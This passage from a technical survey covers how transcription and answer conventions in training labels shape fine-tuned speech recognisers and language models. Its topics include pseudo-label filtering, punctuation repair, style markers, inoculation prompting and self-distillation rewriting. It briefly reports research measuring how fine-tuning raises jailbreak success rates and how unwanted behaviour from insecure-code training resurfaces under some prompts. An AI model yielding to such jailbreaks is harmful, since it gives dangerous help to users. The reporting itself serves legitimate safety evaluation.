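| Repeated five-word phrases | 23,792 | 18,503 |

The student invents and repeats less text than its teacher but misrecognises more words. A filter that removes invented text should reduce invention and repetition, and a much smaller decoder could easily cause more recognition errors, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the filter from that of the change in size. All these scores use normalised text, so they don't show how well the student punctuates.

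### Filtering without human transcripts

Many languages have few human transcripts to check machine transcripts against. In *uDistil-Whisper*, Waheed, Kadaoui and colleagues (2024) tried several filters that work without them, mainly on Arabic. One filter measures how far Whisper's transcript differs from that of a second recogniser, SeamlessM4T. Another uses SONAR, which converts both speech and text into lists of numbers, to check whether the recording's list is similar to the transcript's. Others use Whisper's confidence, the probability a language model assigns to the text, or the resemblance between the recording and a synthetic voice reading the transcript.

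The students' training data came from about 100 hours of Arabic, and each filter discarded roughly 27% of it. The filter based on human transcripts used a lenient threshold of 80%. The table shows the larger student's word error rate (WER).

| Filter | Five standard test sets | Saudi speech | TV in eight dialects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No student (Whisper large-v2) | 41.9% | 69.8% | 74.3% |
| None | 40.1% | 70.7% | 72.5% |
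| Human transcripts | 35.3% | 66.9% | 71.5% |
| Second recogniser | 36.3% | 64.6% | 68.5% |
| Speech–text similarity | 35.5% | 58.7% | 66.5% |

The two best label-free filters did about as well as human transcripts on the standard tests and better on the others. The ranking was different for a smaller student model, whose word error rate on Saudi speech was 74.9% with the similarity filter, 68.6% with the second recogniser and 66.7% with human transcripts. In Swahili, the second recogniser again did about as well as human transcripts.

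Waheed and colleagues also tested how well the filters find bad labels, using a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. The second recogniser scored 0.82, the similarity measure 0.77 and Whisper's confidence only 0.68, which agrees with Hu and colleagues' finding that Whisper often gives wrong transcripts high confidence. A second recogniser can still make the same mistake as the teacher, and if it follows different conventions, it can make a correct label look wrong. It also has to support the language being transcribed.

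Researchers can use several recognisers to produce labels jointly, instead of using them to check each other. In *Better Pseudo-labeling with Multi-ASR Fusion and Error Correction by SpeechLLM*, Prakash, Kumar and colleagues (2025) combined the outputs of Whisper and two other recognisers, either by a vote or with a language model that could also take the recording as input. They then trained new recognisers on the labels. The first row below is for audiobooks and the second for conversations about banking.

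| Test set | Human labels | Labels by vote | Labels by language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | 3.40% | 3.38% | 3.22% |
| Banking conversations | 9.0% | 10.3% | 8.7% |

The language model's labels for the training conversations differed from the human transcripts in 9.3% of words, yet the student trained on its labels did slightly better than the one trained on the human transcripts. Many of the differences were probably harmless variations or scattered mistakes, which do less damage than consistent mistakes. Prakash and colleagues had first fine-tuned the language model on 289 hours of human-transcribed conversations from the same source, so, like Google's teacher, it could learn the transcribers' conventions and pass them on, while the vote had no such training.

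### Mistakes that confidence filters miss

A teacher model that mistranscribes a word the same way every time produces consistently wrong labels, and may assign them high confidence. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with African-accented English in *Pseudo2Real*. In one training recording, the teacher transcribed "survived" as "as a vif". Before training on pseudo-labels, Whisper-tiny, the smallest Whisper model, correctly transcribed "if the child survives" in a test recording. Afterwards, it wrote "if the child is a vice".

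To correct such mistakes without transcripts of the accents in question, they used transcripts of five other accents. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on the human transcripts of those accents and another on pseudo-labels for the same recordings. They then added part of the difference between the two copies' parameters to the student:

$$\theta_{\text{corrected}} = \theta_{\text{student}} + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{human}} - \theta_{\text{pseudo}})$$

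Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction, and values of 0.2 to 0.3 usually worked best. The table shows the average WER over ten accents when the teacher and student were the same Whisper model.

| Training | Whisper-tiny | Whisper-small |
|---|---|---|
| None | 106.5% | 54.9% |
| Pseudo-labels | 89.3% | 47.2% |
| Pseudo-labels, filtered by confidence | 88.7% | 48.8% |
| Pseudo-labels, corrected | 57.7% | 45.0% |
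| Human labels | 62.6% | 41.0% |

Filtering by confidence made little difference. The correction improved Whisper-tiny a lot and Whisper-small a little, but it raised Whisper-small's word error rate on Hausa-accented speech from 58.2% to 78.0%.

The correction may also transfer conventions. The copy trained on human transcripts learned the transcribers' style, so the difference between the two copies should include a shift towards that style. Lin and colleagues don't measure this shift. It can't explain most of the change in Whisper-tiny, whose WER on Ijaw-accented speech fell from 157.7% to 61.3%, but it could account for some of Whisper-small's 2.2-point improvement. A correction based on unpunctuated transcripts could undo the benefit of pseudo-labels for someone who wants to keep Whisper's own punctuation.

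A larger teacher isn't always better. On five of the accents, Whisper-tiny had a word error rate of 55.7% when trained on Whisper-medium's labels and 65.2% when trained on Whisper-large's. Lin and colleagues don't explain the difference, which may be partly due to chance.

### Errors over several generations

A student can serve as the teacher for the next student. At Google, repeating this reduced the large model's WER on voice search from 4.3% to 4.1% and then to 4.0%, but a third generation brought no improvement. With a weaker first teacher, trained without Google's additional unlabelled audio, WER started at 4.5% and did not fall below 4.3%.

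Hwang and colleagues also tested how many human labels to keep when training the second generation.

| Human labels in the mixture | Voice search WER |
|---|---|
| None | 4.1% |
| 1,000 hours | 4.0% |
| 2,000 hours | 4.1% |
| 4,000 hours | 4.2% |
| All | 4.3% |

The benefit of 1,000 hours is too small to distinguish from chance, and adding the same amount made no difference to the small streaming model. Hwang and colleagues still recommend keeping some human labels when training runs over several generations. They warn that labels otherwise get worse because each teacher reinforces its predecessor's mistakes, a problem known as confirmation bias, but they give no figures for this.

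In *Pay Attention to CTC*, Haliassos, Mira and Petridis (2026) worked with a recogniser called USR, which can use sound, lip movements or both. Its teacher is a moving average of the student's recent parameters, so a mistake can pass from teacher to student and back throughout training. USR has a decoder that, like Whisper's, predicts each token from the earlier ones, so one wrong word can lead to more. It also has a simpler output layer, called CTC, which makes a prediction for each short stretch of sound without relying on earlier words.

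The researchers trained versions of the recogniser on different pseudo-labels. They tested each version on talks like those in the training data and on internet videos unlike the training data. Whisper had generated the reference transcripts for the videos.

| Source of the pseudo-labels | Familiar talks, WER | Unfamiliar videos, WER |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder only | 2.8% | 52.3% |
| Decoder and CTC, generated separately | 2.9% | 40.1% |
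| Decoder guided by CTC, and CTC | 3.2% | 24.2% |

The decoder's labels gave the best results on familiar speech and by far the worst on unfamiliar speech. USR's errors also rose sharply on recordings longer than about six seconds, the length of the longest human-labelled recording, even though its unlabelled training data included recordings of up to 24 seconds. USR already discarded pseudo-labels with low confidence, but this evidently didn't prevent these errors.

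Haliassos and colleagues' new version, USR 2.0, alternates at random between the second and third methods in the table. On LibriSpeech, which neither version was trained on, its WER was 15.4%, compared with 25.3% for USR. On the familiar talks, the two versions' scores for sound alone differed by only 0.2 points, so testing only on those talks would hardly have revealed the problem.

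## Repairing the labels or telling the model which convention applies

Replacing human transcripts with machine-made ones brings in the machine's mistakes along with its style. If the human words are good and only their formatting is unsuitable, a trainer can instead repair the labels by adding the missing formatting, or leave them unchanged and mark each one with the convention it follows.

### Copying punctuation from the source

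The safest way to repair the labels is to copy the missing punctuation and capitals from a text that still has them. Meister and colleagues did this to make LibriSpeech-PC, by aligning LibriSpeech with the original books. They discarded a recording if the recovered text differed from the transcript by more than two words, or if the whole passage was in capitals in the book. They also discarded clips shorter than a second, because their punctuation and capitalization were inconsistent, with "One" in one place and "one." in another.

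Meister and colleagues then used the repaired labels to fine-tune a recogniser that had been trained on bare transcripts. On the harder test recordings, its punctuation error rate was 27.4%, compared with 37.4% for a separate model that added punctuation to a recogniser's output. The separate model received only text, whereas the recogniser could also use pauses and intonation.

### Restoring punctuation with a language model

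Most speech corpora have no published book from which to copy punctuation, so researchers use a language model to predict it. Tian, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this for OWSM, an open reproduction of Whisper, in *On the Effects of Heterogeneous Data Sources on Speech-to-Text Foundation Models*. OWSM's training data come from 25 public datasets, some punctuated and some not, and earlier versions of the model produced either style unpredictably.

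Language models sometimes change the words too, so Tian and colleagues added checks:

1. They told the model, Mistral-7B, to restore capitals and punctuation "WITHOUT CHANGING ANY WORDS". The capital letters in the instruction noticeably reduced unwanted edits.
2. They compared the output with the original and accepted only changes of case, changes of punctuation and new punctuation marks.
3. If the two texts still differed by a WER of more than 30%, they left the original alone.

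Suppose the label is "dear me why did you do that" and the model returns "Dear me, why did you do this?". The second step keeps the model's capital, comma and question mark but changes "this" back to "that". The model's wording differs from the label by one word in seven, or 14%, so the repaired label is "Dear me, why did you do that?". If the model returns "Oh dear, why did you do it?", the difference is three word edits, or 43%, and the label stays uncapitalised and unpunctuated.

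The checks may not have caught everything. In the example Tian and colleagues print, "and he made reverence" has become "and made reverence", though this may be the output from before the checks.

On FLEURS, a set of sentences read aloud with its own punctuated references, the new model's English error rate was 15.9% when case and punctuation were counted, down from 17.6%. The error rate for words alone fell by only 0.2 points, so most of the gain came from formatting. The error rate on LibriSpeech fell much further, from 23.2% to 7.8%, but that result is less informative because Mistral had also punctuated the references, so the new model could score well by imitating Mistral's style.

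Mistral was worse at Spanish and French, where it often left the first letter of a sentence in lower case. Even so, the new model's formatted output improved slightly on FLEURS in both languages.

Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Faili and Shakery (2026), in *PersianPunc*, show why an instruction alone isn't enough. They asked GPT-4o to add punctuation to Persian sentences without changing anything else, and it altered words in about 5% of them. It deleted words that seemed unnecessary, corrected apparent mistakes and replaced informal words with formal ones. In a transcript, that last change would replace one convention with another. A smaller model can't alter words, because it only chooses which punctuation mark, if any, follows each one. It also matched the reference punctuation more often than GPT-4o, although it had trained on text from the same sources as the test.

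In *Granary*, Koluguri, Sekoyan and colleagues (2025) used a looser check on 643,000 hours of speech in 25 European languages. Whisper had produced the transcripts, and a second model, Qwen, corrected their punctuation and capitals. If Qwen's version differed from Whisper's by more than 5% of characters, the researchers kept Whisper's version. They allowed this margin so that Qwen could also fix typing errors, but they say the quality of these edits still needs testing.

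A 5% limit on changed characters can let through a serious change. Turning "can" into "can't" in a 60-character sentence changes only about 3% of the characters. The limit can also reject a good repair if it counts punctuation and case. Adding the capital, comma and question mark to "dear me why did you do that" changes 11% of its characters. The check therefore works better on transcripts that already have most of their punctuation, as Whisper's usually do, than on transcripts with no punctuation or capitals.

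### Repairs that need the recording or a rule

A clean transcript doesn't show where a speaker said "um", so Wagner and colleagues trained Whisper to take both a recording and its clean transcript, copy the transcript's words and insert the fillers, repetitions and broken-off words from the recording. On 1,342 meeting excerpts containing rare words, the model got 6.8% of those words right from the recording alone and 96.1% right when it also had the clean transcript. This kind of repair can therefore add one convention while keeping nearly all of the human transcribers' words.

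Simple rules can sometimes imitate a base model's style. The Dutch diarization study *Prompting Whisper for Joint Speech Transcription and Diarization* used a corpus in which utterances often start or stop mid-sentence and sentences lack initial capitals. The researchers added "..." to the incomplete ends, as Whisper does, and capitalised sentences by rule. They wanted to preserve Whisper's use of capitals, but they removed case and punctuation before scoring, so their results don't show whether this worked.

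The same labels kept the speakers' fillers, and fine-tuned Whisper learned to transcribe them. Its success rate on seven common fillers rose from 7% to 63%. The researchers welcomed this change, but it shows that repairing one convention doesn't stop a model from learning the others in the same labels.

### Original or automatic punctuation

In *End-to-end Joint Punctuated and Normalized ASR*, Cui, Sheikh and colleagues (2023) trained small recognisers from scratch on LibriSpeech, using punctuation either from the books or from Rpunct, a language model that restores punctuation and capitals from text alone. The table gives error rates, including errors in punctuation and case, for a recogniser with two decoders, one for punctuated text and one for bare text.

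| Test set | Trained on the books' punctuation | Trained on automatic punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | 8.85% | 11.67% |
| LibriSpeech, harder | 11.76% | 14.88% |
| Common Voice (isolated sentences) | 35.79% | 29.70% |
| AMI (meetings) | 50.18% | 45.43% |

The original punctuation was better on LibriSpeech and worse everywhere else. The two recognisers hardly differed in word errors alone, so nearly all of the difference is in formatting.

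Cui and colleagues suggest that the books' punctuation is inconsistent and sometimes wrong, while Rpunct learned from many kinds of text and produces more typical punctuation. The LibriSpeech test also uses the books' punctuation as its reference, so it has the same bias as the original labels in the Sova-RuDevices experiment.

How LibriSpeech was split into recordings may also matter. Many recordings end at a pause mid-sentence, where the book has a comma or no punctuation. A recogniser trained on them may learn to leave out the final full stop, which would be a mistake on nearly every Common Voice sentence. Rpunct is given only the fragment and may often end it with a full stop. This would help explain why the punctuation error rate on Common Voice was 64% with the books' punctuation and 28% with Rpunct's, but Cui and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

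Training the recogniser on text punctuated by Rpunct worked little better than adding the punctuation with Rpunct afterwards. When Cui and colleagues ran Rpunct on the output of a recogniser trained on bare text, the error rates were 11.70% on clean LibriSpeech and 29.50% on Common Voice, almost the same as those in the table. The main benefit of training on Rpunct's labels was that users no longer needed a second model.

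### Marking the convention

A trainer who has labels in several styles can keep them all by telling the model which style each label uses. An early version appears in *End-to-End Rich Transcription-Style Automatic Speech Recognition with Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021). Its recogniser receives a style token $s$, meaning "rich" or "common", before it writes the first word. It then predicts each token $w_t$ from the recording $X$, the earlier tokens and the style:

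$$P(W \mid X, s) = \prod_{t} P(w_t \mid w_{<t}, X, s)$$

In the earlier example, where 60% of the labels had "dear", the model's probability of writing "dear" settled near 0.6. If a marker separates those labels from the rest, the model can instead learn to be nearly certain whether to write "dear" in each case, and the user can choose the style with the marker.

Wagner and colleagues measured this effect by training Whisper on different mixtures of verbatim and clean transcripts. Without markers, it handled fillers and repetitions inconsistently when verbatim transcripts made up 15% to 85% of the data. With markers, its F1 score for detecting fillers and repetitions was about 80% for every mixture, compared with 2% for the model trained without markers when only 10% of the transcripts were verbatim.

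Markers also preserved the clean style. Against clean German references, the original Whisper had a WER of 5.7%. After fine-tuning, the WER was 4.9% with the marker for clean text but 17.0% without markers, mostly because the model transcribed fillers that the references left out.

Whisper needed little training to follow the markers. Wagner and colleagues froze all its existing weights and trained only the vectors for 27 new tokens. Although the verbatim training data were all in English, this raised the model's score for German fillers and repetitions from 10% to 79%, and its English score from 12% to 53%. Whisper evidently could already write in a verbatim style but rarely did so.

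Marking and repair can be combined. In *Less is More*, Puvvada, Żelasko and colleagues (2024) trained Canary, Nvidia's speech recogniser, with a control token that turns punctuation and capitals on or off. About 48,000 of its 81,500 hours of speech had punctuated transcripts, some of which the team had repaired with other models. With the token, the team could keep the remaining transcripts unpunctuated instead of discarding them or using a language model to punctuate them. The team removed case and punctuation before scoring transcripts, so the reported error rates don't measure how well the token works.

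Cui and colleagues tested how few punctuated labels such a system needs. They gave one recogniser a code for the desired style and reduced the punctuated share of its training labels from 50% to 5%. The punctuation error rate rose only from 29.3% to 31.6%, but the capitalisation error rate rose from 34.9% to 58.6%. Names may explain some of the difference, because a recogniser has to learn many of them one by one but can learn where sentences end from a few examples.

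A program can easily strip the punctuation from punctuated labels. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptASR for contextualized ASR with controllable style*, did this at random during training and marked the chosen style with an unrelated piece of text written in it. Their recogniser learned to copy the marker's style, and its word accuracy was about the same in both styles. On clean audiobook recordings, its normalised WER was 2.48% when it wrote in capitals without punctuation and 2.38% when it wrote ordinary text.

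Training on punctuated text can otherwise reduce word accuracy slightly. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, the word error rate on clean LibriSpeech was 2.18% for a recogniser trained only on unpunctuated text and 2.45% for one trained only on punctuated text. *Libriheavy* (2023) reports that this gap is large for small training sets but becomes negligible as the sets grow.

Some recognisers follow the style of the text they receive as context, even without special markers. In an example from *OWSM-CTC* (2024), a recogniser normally writes with capitals and punctuation, but it writes in lower case without punctuation when given an unpunctuated previous sentence as context. According to the paper, such prompts aren't guaranteed to work.

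### A setting between two styles

*Reverb* (Bhandari, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a speech recogniser from the transcription company Rev that lets users set how verbatim its transcripts are, on a continuous scale from zero to one. Rev trained it on 120,000 hours of speech with verbatim transcripts and 80,000 hours with lightly edited ones. Extra weights in the first and last blocks of the encoder and decoder handle the difference between the two styles.

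In a printed example, the transcript begins "and and if you if you try" at one end of the scale, "and if you if you try" at the middle setting, and "and if you try" at the other end. The training transcripts came in only two styles, but Rev's team found that readers preferred the middle setting for captions. The control doesn't cover punctuation, which Rev's commercial system adds in a later step.

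### Format instructions

Language models can use an ordinary instruction as the marker of which convention applies. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) discusses InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about images. Its training data included both natural conversations and datasets with one-word answers. When a user showed it an odd picture and asked "Is this unusual? Please explain in detail", it answered "yes".

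Liu and colleagues give two reasons. The prompts for the short-answer data were little more than "Q:" and "A:" and didn't specify that the answer should be short. InstructBLIP's developers had also frozen its language model and trained only the part that passes image information to it, and that part may have been too limited to control answer length.

For their own model, LLaVA-1.5, they trained the language model and added the sentence "Answer the question using a single word or phrase" to the short-answer questions. LLaVA-1.5 then gave one-word answers when asked for them and paragraphs when asked for detail. It also followed some format instructions that weren't in its training data. When told to reply "Unanswerable" if a picture didn't contain enough information, it did so on 67.8% of such questions, up from 11.1%.

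The numerical evidence that the instruction prevented short answers is weaker. The table shows scores for an early version of the model on MME, which uses yes-or-no questions, and MM-Vet, which tests conversation about images.

| Training data | MME | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA data | 809.6 | 25.5 |
| With short-answer data added | 1197.0 | 27.7 |
| With the format instruction as well | 1323.8 | 26.3 |

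The instruction helped on the yes-or-no questions but slightly lowered the conversation score, which the short-answer data hadn't damaged. That drop could be chance. The evidence for the instruction is therefore mainly the printed conversations, and the models in the InstructBLIP comparison also differ in which parts their developers trained.

In a cleaner test, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025, *Inoculation Prompting*) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and all in capitals. Without any added instruction, the model learned both habits and used them on unrelated questions. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it for testing, the model answered in English but often still used capitals. When the added instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish in normal case.

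This works even though no training example shows the model answering in English. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. A base model told to speak Spanish already gives Spanish words a high probability, so they produce only small gradients. In a related experiment on insecure code, an instruction that didn't mention the unwanted behaviour had no such effect.

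The protection isn't complete. After similar training on insecure code, some prompts still brought back the unwanted behaviour, including some that hadn't appeared in training. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) develops a version that uses the instruction only on examples with the unwanted trait. The other examples get prompts that are neutral, unrelated or ask for the opposite, and the paper reports that this narrows the range of prompts that bring the trait back.

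### Choosing between them

| Method | What it needs | What it can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Self-labelling | A base model that can transcribe the recordings, or easier versions of them, accurately | The base model's whole style, including its mistakes |
| Repair | A source text, a reliable restoration model or a known rule | The human words, with the formatting of whatever supplied the repair |
| Marking | Labels sorted by convention, and a model that knows or can learn each one | Several styles, which the user can choose between |

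Repairing the labels is enough when the trainer knows which conventions differ and can recover them. It is particularly useful when the base model transcribes the recordings badly, because the repaired labels keep the words that people transcribed. Telling the model which convention applies is enough when the data already contain the wanted style, or when the base model has it and a prompt can account for the difference in the labels.

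In Ma and colleagues' target-speaker experiment, the trainers could have used LibriSpeech-PC's punctuated text as labels. The adapted model would then have learned the punctuation of old books, which differs slightly from Whisper's. Marking the convention would have been less reliable, because every LibriSpeech transcript is unpunctuated. The trainers could have described that style in a prompt during training and removed the prompt afterwards. Tan and colleagues did this with Spanish, but they tested it on language models, not speech recognisers.

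Someone also has to notice a convention before they can repair the labels or tell the model which convention applies. The DiCoW team noticed the extra timestamps in their labels only after training a model on them. If Whisper had generated those labels, including the timestamps, they would have followed its format without anyone needing to know what the format was.

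## Rewriting human answers in a language model's own words

For a language model, labelling conventions mostly concern an answer's length, tone and layout. If a user asks for three types of machine learning algorithm, a chatbot may write a numbered list with a few sentences on each, while the answer in Alpaca, a well-known training set, is a single sentence naming them. Both answers are correct. A trainer can restore punctuation without changing the words, but has to rewrite nearly all of an answer to change its length and tone. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, therefore had the base model rewrite every answer before they trained it on the results. They called this self-distillation fine-tuning, or SDFT. A 2026 method that uses the model as its own teacher during training has the same name, so "rewriting SDFT"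 is a clearer name for the 2024 method.

### From a human answer to a training label

Rewriting SDFT has three steps:

1. Show the base model a question $x$ and the dataset's answer $y$, and ask it to write its own response with the answer as a guide.
2. If the question has a definite final answer, check that the rewritten version $\tilde{y}$ reaches it. If it doesn't, go back to the original.
3. Fine-tune the model to produce the chosen text from the question alone.

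With $\Phi_0$ for the base model's parameters and $\Phi$ for the parameters in training, this is

$$\tilde{y} \sim P_{\Phi_0}(\,\cdot \mid x, y), \qquad y' = \begin{cases} \tilde{y} & \text{if the final answers match} \\ y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}, \qquad \mathcal{L}(\Phi) = -\log P_{\Phi}(y' \mid x)$$

The loss is the usual cross-entropy with a different label.

One of Yang and colleagues' examples comes from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Lisa, Jack and Tommy earn $60 washing cars. Lisa earns half of it, Tommy earns half as much as Lisa, and the question is how much more Lisa earned than Tommy. The dataset's solution is three short lines of arithmetic and "The answer is 15." The base model's version begins "Here is the response:", puts the same arithmetic into sentences and ends "Therefore, the answer is 15." The final answers match, so the model's version becomes the label.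 Rewriting can add a small convention of its own, since the opening words look like a reaction to the request for a rewrite and the model might not have used them if it had simply answered the question.

The method changes the style of answers but keeps their label errors, and can even add new ones. In an example from Dolly, a set of answers written by people, the original wrongly classifies Tennessee as a city, and the rewritten version adds bullet points but keeps the mistake. In another example, about selecting parts of a Python list, the base model adds explanations to the human answer, and two are wrong. It writes that `a[-2]` returns the last two elements, when it returns only the second from the end, and that `a[1:3:2]` returns three elements, when it returns one. The check in the second step can't catch these errors because an explanation has no final answer to compare.

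In *RAFT*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) use a more general check. They convert the human answer and the model's rewrite into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and keep the rewrite only if the lists are similar enough. This should catch a rewrite that goes off topic, but probably not one that changes a single digit. Another model then merges the two versions, so the final label is no longer entirely in the base model's words.

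### Results on Llama 2

Yang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 Meta model that is very weak by current standards. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on several datasets, usually with about 2,000 examples, and used nearly identical settings for original and rewritten answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three tests: OpenFunctions (writing a call to a given software function), GSM8K and HumanEval (164 programming problems).

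| Training data | OpenFunctions | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 19.6 | 29.4 | 13.4 |
| OpenFunctions, original | 34.8 | 21.5 | 9.8 |
| OpenFunctions, rewritten | 36.6 | 29.1 | 15.2 |
| GSM8K, original | 17.9 | 31.9 | 12.2 |
| GSM8K, rewritten | 17.9 | 34.4 | 14.6 |
| MagiCoder (programming), original | 3.6 | 23.2 | 18.9 |
| MagiCoder, rewritten | 8.0 | 24.9 | 18.3 |

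Training on the original OpenFunctions answers lowered the model's maths score by eight points, while training on the rewritten ones caused almost no loss. After training on MagiCoder, the model solved one fewer HumanEval problem with the rewritten answers than with the originals. Rewriting the MagiCoder answers also did little to stop the training from ruining the model's function calls.

The differences in general helpfulness and safety were much larger. Yang and colleagues measured helpfulness with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 varied requests with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 rates the tested model's answer as better. To measure safety, they sent the model harmful requests with a jailbreak attached, which is a string of characters designed to make the model comply. They counted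 a response as safe if a keyword search found a typical refusal phrase, such as "I cannot".

| Training data | Win rate, original | Win rate, rewritten | Safe under jailbreak, original | Safe under jailbreak, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 66.04% | – | 88.85% | – |
| OpenFunctions | 35.49% | 67.66% | 87.31% | 94.42% |
| GSM8K | 23.38% | 66.73% | 54.81% | 65.58% |
| MagiCoder | 76.52% | 76.09% | 83.65% | 88.65% |
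| Alpaca | 27.62% | 65.07% | 52.69% | 86.15% |
| Dolly | 22.09% | 61.60% | 26.54% | 72.69% |
| OpenHermes | 65.28% | 72.91% | 61.54% | 87.50% |

The two scores for rewritten Dolly answers come from different runs, in which Yang and colleagues tried two wordings of the rewriting instruction. One gave a win rate of 61.60% and a safe rate of 69.62%, and the other gave 57.52% and 72.69%. Both results are far better than those from training on the original answers. HumanEval is another case in which rewriting did worse, as the model scored 17.1% after training on the original Dolly answers and 14.0% or 14.6% after training on rewritten ones.

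Training all the parameters gave a similar pattern, as did using the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The newer Llama-3-8B-Instruct was less fragile. After training on the original OpenFunctions answers, its win rate rose from 75.3% to 79.8%, although its safe rate under jailbreaks fell from 94.8% to 79.8%. Training on the rewritten answers gave a win rate of 82.2% and a safe rate of 96.2%.

Yang and colleagues also mixed original and rewritten answers in different proportions. With a larger share of rewritten answers, the scores for maths, safety and helpfulness rose, the parameters moved less from their original values, and the tuned model's responses became more similar to the base model's. We would expect this dose-response pattern if the rewriting was responsible. However, the similarity scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because Yang and colleagues computed them on responses to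 harmful requests. The base model refuses nearly all of these requests, so a model that stops refusing will look less similar.

### Changed style and lost ability

Much of the fall in win rate from 66% to 22% probably reflects a change in style rather than a loss of ability. The clearest case is GSM8K, where training on the human solutions made the model better at maths but cut its win rate to 23%. Those solutions are a few lines of arithmetic, and a model that has learned to answer every request that briefly will lose most comparisons, however much it knows. AI judges also tend to prefer longer answers. On multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, where style hardly matters, Yang and colleagues found only marginal changes after fine-tuning on any of the datasets.

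The source of the answers matters less than their style. Alpaca's answers came from text-davinci-003, the same model that AlpacaEval uses for comparison, and training on them cut the win rate to 28%. GPT-4 wrote most of OpenHermes, and training on it barely changed the win rate.

Even losses on tests that score only whether an answer is correct, such as the fall in maths after training on OpenFunctions, may partly reflect style. A language model of this kind works through a problem in the text it writes, so one that has learned to give short answers has less room for working and will make more mistakes. One could test this by asking the tuned model for long, step-by-step answers and seeing how much of the score returns, but Yang and colleagues don't report such a test.

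The safety scores come from a keyword search, which can mistake an apology followed by dangerous instructions for a refusal and can miss a refusal in unfamiliar words. After the model was trained on Dolly's original answers, the search still classified its responses to 82% of harmful requests as safe when no jailbreak was used, so the model evidently still refused in words the search recognised. New wording is therefore unlikely to explain why its safe rate fell to 27% under jailbreaks. The model seems to have become much more vulnerable to jailbreaks, although the search can't show how many of its answers were really harmful.

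### The distribution-gap explanation

Yang and colleagues attribute forgetting to the gap between the dataset's answers and the text the base model would write. As in the earlier calculation for "dear", unexpected tokens cause much larger changes than expected ones. A token can be unexpected because it carries new information or because a person phrased the sentence differently than the model would. Rewriting the answers in the model's own words should remove most of the tokens that are unexpected only because of phrasing.

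Researchers usually measure how unexpected a text is by its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} \log P_{\Phi_0}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2.

Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, tested whether familiar wording helps a model learn. They first compared training on human answers with training on answers by GPT-4 and Claude. The GPT-4 and Claude answers had lower perplexity and usually gave better results, but they also came from stronger models and often contained more detail. To separate wording from content, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 write answers and then paraphrase them, sorted the versions by perplexity, and trained Mistral-7B on each set. On GSM8K, the model scored 60.0% with the low-perplexity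 versions and 54.7% with the high-perplexity ones. On algebra, it scored 30.3% and 23.1%. If the paraphrases preserved the reasoning, the wording caused the difference in scores. The experiment measured how well the model learned the trained task, but did not test forgetting.

Their evidence on forgetting comes from comparing GPT-4's answers with human ones. The original Mistral scored 41.3% on GSM8K. Its score fell to 25.8% after training on human explanations for commonsense questions and rose to 46.2% after training on GPT-4's explanations for the same questions. However, Llama 2 did about as well on GSM8K after training on human algebra solutions as after training on GPT-4's.

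Ren and colleagues also had Mistral rewrite human answers, much as in rewriting SDFT, and discarded any rewrites that failed an answer check. For GSM8K, 73.7% passed, and training on them gave a score of 51.0%, compared with 43.4% for all the human answers. For algebra, only 24% passed. Training on those 240 or so rewrites gave 19.6%, compared with 17.4% for human answers to the same problems and 20.6% for all 1,000 human answers. Rewriting is therefore least useful for the tasks a model is worst at, because a weak model can't correctly restate solutions that are too hard for it. Rewriting SDFT would have kept the human answers for about three quarters of the algebra problems.

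Another option is to correct the model's own attempt. Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 correct Mistral's answers with as few changes as possible. Mistral scored 31.4% in algebra after training on the corrected answers, compared with 30.2% after training on GPT-4's own answers. This method needs a stronger model to make the corrections, and GPT-4 sometimes left mistakes in.

### When perplexity misleads

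Low perplexity doesn't guarantee that a text is in a model's own style. A repetitive, step-by-step answer is easy to predict once it has begun, even if the model would rarely generate one. Perplexity also depends on exact wording, so a sentence may get a low probability because the model could have phrased the same idea in many other ways.

Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, try to correct for this with self-aligned perplexity. They first have the model answer a different question $x'$, and put its answer $M(x')$ in the prompt as an example of style. They then compute the perplexity of the candidate answer as before:

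$$\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{self}}(y \mid x) = \mathrm{PPL}\big(y \mid x,\; M(x')\big)$$

For GSM8K, Claude's direct answers had lower ordinary perplexity than step-by-step ones (1.96 against 2.09), so that measure favoured them for training Mistral. The step-by-step answers had lower self-aligned perplexity (2.26 against 2.45), and training on them did produce the better model, which scored 62.7% against 59.2%.

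Choosing the source of answers for each task by self-aligned perplexity, on samples of 50, gave a small average benefit. Average accuracy was 64.19%, compared with 62.97% for the average source and about 63.5% for the best single source. Ren and colleagues again measured only the trained tasks, so the result doesn't show that self-aligned perplexity predicts forgetting.

### Skipping the unlikely tokens

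Rewritten answers differ from human ones in many ways besides perplexity. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, isolated the effect of unlikely tokens by keeping the human answers and leaving those tokens out of the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\Phi) = -\sum_t m_t \log P_\Phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad m_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P_{\Phi_0}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \ge 1/\tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

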